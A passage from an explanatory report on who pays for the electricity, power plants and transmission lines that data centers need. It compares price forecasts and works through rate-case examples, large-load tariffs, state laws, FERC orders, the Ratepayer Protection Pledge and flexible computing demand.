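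The Dallas Fed's earlier results range from 20% to 50% because they assume different levels of demand, with everything else held the same. The location of that demand may help explain the 2026 study's 57%. Texas overtakes Virginia by 2030 in Cleanview's list of projects, and the share of computing in Virginia and the Carolinas falls to 19% in Kay and colleagues' forecast. If the 2026 study kept new demand as heavily concentrated in Virginia as the white paper did, it may place more of the growth there than developers now plan.

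The forecasts for Texas differ mainly in whether they assume supply can respond to demand. The forecasts of 79% and a doubling assume it can't, while the 2026 study assumes Texas can build gas plants. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, the same data centers raise household costs by 44% less when companies can build gas plants nearby.

Data centers could also put less pressure on prices a few years after 2030, because the power supply would have had more time to grow. Rhodium Group found that extra data center demand would barely change grid capacity by 2030, but it expects a much larger response by 2035. Depending on policy and fuel prices, that response could be mostly gas, or it could include more than twice as much new solar as in Rhodium's baseline.

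The choice of baseline matters as much as either of these. The 2026 study compares 2030 with a future where data centers stop growing, but Kay and colleagues compare 2028 with one with no data centers. Their 12.3% therefore includes the effect of data centers that already exist. If existing data centers would still raise prices by 6.9% in 2028, growth after 2025 adds only about 5%. At the same pace, it would add about 9% by 2030, near the bottom of the 2026 study's national range.

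That figure is probably too low for a fair comparison, because dispatch prices leave out the cost of having enough power plants. The 2026 study's prices probably include part of that cost. In PJM, higher capacity prices could add roughly 11%, as estimated in the previous section.

The January 2026 report from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, is harder to compare. Like the 2026 study, it used a model that allows for new power plants, but its main result is that clean energy for data centers could avoid trillions of dollars in costs. That total can't be converted into a percentage change in the 2030 price.

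The forecasts differ much more for Virginia than they do nationally. If existing data centers already raise northern Virginia's wholesale price by 15% and further growth raises it by another 57%, their total effect would be about 81%. Capacity costs and a heavier concentration of data centers could explain some of the difference between 15% and 81%, but an increase that large in four years would still be extraordinary.

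## Who pays for the power plants and lines built for data centers?

All of a utility's customers usually share the cost of the plants and lines it builds for data centers, unless regulators or a contract assign that cost to the data centers. *Connection Costs*, a September 2025 brief from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, counted more than $4.3 billion of new grid connections that utilities in seven PJM states were spreading over all their customers. *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consulting firm E3 that Amazon paid for, estimated that a typical Amazon data center pays its utility $3.4 million a year more than it costs to serve. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the advocacy group counts only what the new lines cost, while E3 also counts what data centers pay.

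### How a rate case divides costs

Once a state commission sets a utility's total revenue, it divides that total among classes of customers, such as households, businesses and large users. Beer and colleagues describe the usual steps. Analysts first sort the utility's costs into generation, transmission, distribution and customer services such as billing, then sort each cost by its cause. Fuel costs depend on how much energy customers use, the size of plants and lines depends mainly on peak demand, and billing costs depend on the number of customers. Each class pays according to its share of each cause, and the commission designs rates to collect that amount.

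Suppose a utility sells 9 terawatt-hours a year and has to collect $900 million. Of that, $400 million depends on energy use, $450 million on peak demand and $50 million on the number of customers.

| | Share of energy | Share of peak | Share of customers | Amount owed | Average price per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 40% | 50% | 90% | $430 million | 11.9 cents |
| Businesses | 35% | 35% | 10% | $302.5 million | 9.6 cents |
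| Large users | 25% | 15% | Almost 0% | $167.5 million | 7.4 cents |

Large users pay the least per kilowatt-hour because they use power steadily and add relatively little to peak demand. But how the commission divides costs also depends on judgment. Dividing the $450 million according to energy use instead of peak demand would shift $45 million of the cost from households to large users. Either method is defensible because a utility builds plants both to meet peak demand and to supply energy all year.

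These choices may already have cost households money. Millican, Arent and Sandalow (2026) report in *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* that household bills rose about 27% between 2019 and 2024, compared with about 19% for commercial and industrial customers. They attribute part of the gap to methods that have shielded large commercial users. Google's charitable arm supported their paper, but this conclusion doesn't suit the funder.

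### One new line, charged two ways

In another example, a utility's transmission network costs $200 million a year, and the commission divides that cost among customers in proportion to their peak demand. Households use 1,000 megawatts at the peak, businesses 700 and large users 300. A data center then adds 500 megawatts and needs a new line that costs $60 million a year. The commission can divide the whole $260 million among everyone, or it can charge the data center for the new line and divide only the cost of the old network.

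| Yearly payments | Before the data center | Everyone shares the new line | The data center pays for the new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $100 million | $104 million | $80 million |
| Businesses | $70 million | $72.8 million | $56 million |
| Other large users | $30 million | $31.2 million | $24 million |
| Data center | None | $52 million | $100 million |

If the utility has 500,000 households, sharing the cost of the line adds $8 a year to each household's bill, while charging it to the data center saves each household $40.

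When all customers share the cost of the line, households pay $24 million toward it. Their total rises by only $4 million because the data center takes over $20 million of what they used to pay for the old network. An advocate could correctly say that households are paying for a data center's line, but E3 tests whether the data center pays at least as much as it adds to the utility's costs. Here it adds $60 million and pays $52 million, so other customers subsidize it by $8 million. If the line cost $40 million a year, the data center would pay $48 million and pass E3's test, although households would still pay $16 million toward the line.

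### The case that households subsidize data centers

A small data center connects to local distribution lines, and the state regulates what it pays. One that needs 100 megawatts or more often connects directly to high-voltage transmission lines, and the federal regulator, FERC, oversees those rates. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the cost of such a connection then becomes hard to trace. The utility puts the project in its local transmission plan, which PJM doesn't have to approve, and combines the cost with all its other transmission costs. The state commission receives a single total to divide among customers, so it can't tell how much of it one data center caused.

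The group found 130 such projects in the 2024 plans, and new customers were paying for only six of them. Virginia had 60 projects costing almost $2 billion, and Ohio had 37 costing $1.3 billion.

The $4.3 billion is the full cost of projects that entered PJM's plan in 2024. Customers will pay it off over decades, so the brief's claim that utilities passed it on to them in 2024 alone is an overstatement. If utilities collect 12% of the cost each year to cover depreciation, upkeep, taxes and their return, these projects add about $520 million a year to bills. That is about a twelfth of the $6.3 billion that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers in the latest capacity auction. Jacobs (2025), in *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the Receipts*, reported another $2.5 billion of connections in early plans for 2025.

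Some of the projects may not be for data centers. Each project in the tables that Jacobs (2025) compiled for *Connection Costs* serves a single large customer, which the utilities "often" identified as a data center.

The group also leaves out what these customers pay toward transmission. Connecting a 300-megawatt customer in Maryland cost $35.4 million. If 12% of that is charged each year, it comes to 0.16 cents per kilowatt-hour for a customer running around the clock. The average American customer pays about 1.8 cents for transmission, judging by the American Public Power Association's breakdown of retail prices. Large users pay less than the average, but the Maryland customer probably covers the cost of its own connection. By the same calculation, a $140 million project for a 77-megawatt customer in Virginia comes to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so other customers probably pay part of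 it.

The $4.3 billion covers only local connections. It excludes the power plants that data centers need and the larger lines that carry power across the region, which could cost much more.

Researchers at Harvard Law School reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and, in 2025, questioned whether regulators can keep data centers' energy costs out of other customers' bills, according to Millican and colleagues. One problem is that utilities often serve data centers under confidential contracts. Beer and colleagues reply that regulators still review these contracts and check whether the revenue covers the cost of service. That review is a safeguard, but the public can't check the regulators' work.

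Some rules for new connections also suit a factory better than a data center. At Mississippi Power, according to Riu and colleagues, the utility covers the cost of a line up to three times the annual revenue it expects from the business, and the business pays the rest. A 100-megawatt data center running constantly would pay about $75 million a year at the average industrial price, so the utility would cover the first $225 million of the line's cost.

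The greatest risk may be equipment that nobody uses. If the data center in the example closes after a few years, the remaining customers have to pay the whole $260 million. Each household then pays $60 a year more than before the data center came. This happens even if the commission had charged the data center for the new line, because the utility no longer has that customer to bill.

The expected need for capacity can shrink quickly, as it did with PJM's emergency purchase. If PJM had signed contracts for the full amount before utilities cut the forecasts that Howland described, customers could have paid about $1.3 billion a year for capacity they didn't need. However, the surplus would also have lowered prices in later auctions.

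### The case that data centers pay their way

Riu and colleagues got the $3.4 million figure by modeling Amazon data centers served by four utilities: Dominion Energy in Virginia, Pacific Gas and Electric in California, Entergy in Mississippi and Umatilla Electric Cooperative in Oregon. They estimated what Amazon would pay each utility in 2025 under existing rates, then subtracted the utility's marginal cost, meaning what it spends on the extra energy, generating capacity and power lines. The average surplus was $33,500 per megawatt, or about $3.4 million for a 100-megawatt data center, and none of the utilities lost money.

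Amazon supplied much of the data and reviewed the analysis before publication. The result is a projection for 2025 rather than a record of what Amazon paid.

The surplus is also a small difference between two large numbers. If the data center pays about $75 million a year, the surplus is less than 5% of its bill and would disappear if serving it cost 5% more than E3 estimated. That could easily happen. E3 did the modeling in 2024 and 2025, and the report acknowledges that new power plants have become more expensive and that capacity prices have surged in PJM. E3 still expects a surplus. For 2030, it projects $3.3 million if utilities build both gas and solar plants to serve the data center, and $6.1 million if they build only gas.

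A more serious problem is that E3 examined each data center in isolation, without modeling changes in overall supply and demand. The surplus therefore doesn't account for any increase in the wholesale price that other customers pay. When PJM's capacity price is below its cap, a data center that raises the price by 7 cents per megawatt-day costs other customers as much as the $3.4 million surplus.

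Households may not receive the surplus. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, told regulators that revenue from data centers lowers rates only for its largest class of customers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Even if the whole surplus went to households, a utility with a million of them could give each one only about $3.40 a year.

E3's study for the Virginia legislature's audit commission is better evidence, because the funder doesn't sell computing or electricity. As Beer and colleagues summarize it, E3 found no sign that data centers were shifting or had shifted costs to households or small businesses. Beer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the whole country, but the Data Center Coalition funded their work, and they acknowledge that there are few studies. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), also by E3, analyzes data centers'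 costs and revenues and was funded by the data center developer CloudHQ. Much of the evidence on this side comes from a single consulting firm, and companies with a stake in the answer paid for most of it.

Data centers have probably covered most of the cost of the equipment utilities built specifically for them. Whether they have left other customers better off also depends on how much they raised the price of power, which none of these calculations establishes.

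### Tariffs with minimum payments and exit fees

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms that applies only to very large users. Once a state commission approves one, it is legally binding on both the utility and the customer. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 new ones since 2018, including 30 in 2025 and 2026. Typical terms include:

- a minimum payment, often for 70% to 90% of the capacity the customer reserved, even if it uses less
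- a contract of five to 15 years or more, with a fee for leaving early
- a deposit or other collateral
- payment in advance for lines and substations that serve only that customer.

Suppose a data center reserves 500 megawatts at $200,000 per megawatt a year but uses only 200. Without a minimum charge, it pays $40 million instead of the $100 million the utility planned on. If it must pay for at least 80% of the capacity it reserved, it pays $80 million, which reduces the shortfall from $60 million to $20 million.

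The protection ends with the contract. If a $500 million line loses value evenly over 40 years, customers still have $350 million to pay off when a 12-year contract expires. Paying for the line in advance avoids this problem, but data centers rarely pay in advance for a share of a power plant.

E3's *Large loads and data centers* describes an analysis of GS-5, Dominion's new rate class for very large customers in Virginia. In most scenarios, a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center paid more than it cost to serve. If the data center opened late or never opened, its collateral and exit fees greatly reduced the cost to other customers.

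Jacobs argues that such reforms "do not change who pays for the new costs", because they only guarantee that a data center will pay its ordinary bill for 10 to 15 years. This is true of minimum payments. In the earlier example, they would guarantee the data center's $52 million but not cover the remaining $8 million cost of serving it. But tariffs that make a data center pay for its own line do change who pays for that line.

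The Detroit utility DTE estimates that its data center contracts could reduce residential costs by 8%. Millican and colleagues caution that such figures are projections and that state commissions will have to check whether the savings appear.

### State laws and local votes

Legislatures can require terms that a commission might otherwise leave to negotiation. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 requires the state's commission to put data centers and cryptocurrency miners that use more than 20 megawatts in a separate customer class, with contracts of at least ten years and minimum payments. The act applies to investor-owned utilities, so it doesn't cover Umatilla Electric Cooperative, which serves the Oregon data centers in E3's study. A Maryland law passed the same year requires utilities to keep connection costs separate from other transmission costs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.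 That requirement would help close the gap between federal and state regulation.

In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which introduced a nonrefundable fee of about $50,000 per megawatt for large new connections, required financial guarantees, and created a queue that favors projects ready to build. A one-gigawatt request therefore costs about $50 million, which discourages developers from making the same request in several places. The law should make demand forecasts more reliable, so utilities are less likely to build for data centers that never open. In the short run, the pause on new data centers that Governor Greg Abbott announced in August 2026 may matter more.

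On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states took part in 41 local votes on restricting data centers and sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. These measures affect where companies can build but don't change how regulators divide the cost of power plants and lines.

### Federal orders and PJM's terms

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC take charge of connecting large users to the transmission system and make them pay for all the network upgrades they require. In June 2026, the commissioners voted unanimously for a weaker measure that didn't claim that authority but ordered grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones, according to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators*. The orders cover users of more than 50 megawatts that connect to lines above 69 kilovolts, according to the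 law firm White & Case. They apply to six grid operators but not to ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid.

The orders bind the grid operators, but they don't themselves make data centers pay for anything. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order doesn't address who pays for network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

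Grid operators filed their replies on 16 November. PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Miller (2026) argued on 1 December in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that this would slow down both. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity customers, so the objection is partly self-interested. But slower construction of power plants would be bad for households too.

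PJM's board had already decided that large new users would have to bring their own generating capacity or let PJM cut their power when supplies were short, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. This more direct approach would have helped other customers more than most tariffs do, because every new data center would have either added supply or used less power during shortages.

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC found PJM was intruding on the states' authority and might be discriminating between customers. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that FERC kept two small parts. FERC also denied an earlier complaint by the market monitor, which wanted PJM to make large users wait until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them.

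In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service to data centers next to power plants. One lets a data center start up before the necessary grid upgrades are finished if it accepts interruptions (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*). In June 2026, FERC set rates and terms for three of these services (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing*, 2026).

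Whether this helps other customers depends on whether the power plant is new. A new plant adds supply, but if a data center takes the output of an existing nuclear plant, the market loses cheap electricity that everyone else has to replace.

The US Department of Energy has asked PJM to do more to protect other customers. In an October filing, the department argued that tracking whether projects open, shrink or disappear would help assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible, as Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. This tracking would be useful for the emergency purchase, where the dispute is partly over who should pay if the expected data centers don't arrive.

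### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026, as the American Public Power Association reported. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they will build, bring or buy the new generation they need and pay for all the power delivery upgrades that serve their data centers. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity.

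The pledge is voluntary and covers only the companies that signed it. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes it as the industry's own commitment rather than a new legal mandate. The president's proclamation calls the commitments national policy, but it contains no penalties, deadlines or reporting requirements. A promise becomes enforceable only when a company puts it in a contract or a state commission puts it in a tariff.

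The proclamation also says the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs won't increase household electricity costs. Paying for their own plants and lines isn't enough to keep that promise. If a data center opens in 2027 and its new gas plant opens in 2030, other customers could pay higher wholesale prices for three years. The companies would have to add supply by the time their data centers open, which is difficult while gas turbines have three-year backlogs.

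### Shifting a cost and reducing it

Large-load tariffs determine who pays a utility's costs, but they can't by themselves stop a higher wholesale price from raising everyone's bills. In the earlier example, each household saves $3.33 a month if the data center pays for its own line. Suppose the data center also raises the wholesale price from $30 to $42 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses one megawatt-hour a month then pays $12 more if its supplier passes on the full increase. After the $3.33 saving, its monthly bill rises by $8.67.

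This is already a large part of the problem in PJM. Millican and colleagues report that Berkeley Lab expects capacity payments to add about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to wholesale costs there across 2025 and 2026. That would be $15 a month for the same household. Most of that money goes to existing power plants, so a commission has no new equipment costs to assign to data centers.

More supply would reduce the price itself, and some of it could come from existing power lines. Utilities usually base limits on how much power a line can carry on cautious assumptions about the weather. PPL Electric in Pennsylvania installed sensors that measure the actual conditions, which reduced congestion by up to 65% on the monitored lines and saved more than $50 million. Utilities have little incentive to do this because they earn a return on building new lines, not on making better use of old ones.

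### Flexible data centers

Data centers can also lower the price by moving some of their computing to hours when power is plentiful. In modeling of Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the western grid, this lowered costs by up to 5%, with the largest saving in Texas, according to MIT Climate's *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (2025). The researchers tested cases where 1% to 100% of computing was flexible and could be shifted within windows of one to 24 hours.

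That 5% is a saving on building and running the whole system, not on household bills. The effect on wholesale prices could be larger. The region in the earlier example has 10 gigawatts of wind and nuclear plants that cost $5 per megawatt-hour to run, 8 gigawatts of gas plants at $30 and 4 gigawatts of coal plants at $42. Demand is 20 gigawatts for eight hours a day and 15 gigawatts for the other 16. If data centers move 3 gigawatts of demand out of the busy hours and spread the work over the rest of the day, the region no longer needs its coal plants.

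| | Fixed demand | Flexible data centers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the busy hours | $42 | $30 | −29% |
| Daily production cost | $6.19 million | $6.00 million | −3% |
| Daily payments at the wholesale price | $13.92 million | $12.00 million | −14% |

Customers save ten times as much as the system does, because they no longer pay the coal price for power from cheaper plants. But those plants earn less, so some could close over time, and part of the saving might not last.

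Flexibility can lower or raise carbon dioxide emissions. In the MIT modeling, it lowered them by up to 40% in Texas, where data centers could use more wind and solar power. In the Mid-Atlantic and the West, it raised them by as much as 3%, because steadier demand let the remaining coal plants run more evenly. When the researchers made wind and solar 30% more expensive in Texas, the reduction there disappeared.

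It is uncertain how much computing data centers can move. Millican and colleagues report that a data center adjusted 10% to 40% of its workload during a simulated peak in an Arizona pilot by DCFlex, a group of utilities, grid operators and technology companies. This is promising, but one pilot can't show what thousands of data centers would do on a hot afternoon while customers are using them. Companies also lose money when chips they spent billions on are idle.

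Flexible data centers could shift costs to households if regulators don't adjust the rates. Many utilities divide network costs according to demand in a few peak hours. If the data center in the earlier example shut down during those hours, its share of the $260 million would fall to zero and households would pay $130 million instead of $104 million, even though the data center would still use its line for the rest of the year. A commission can prevent this by charging for the capacity a data center reserves on its line, while still rewarding it if its flexibility reduces the need for new plants.
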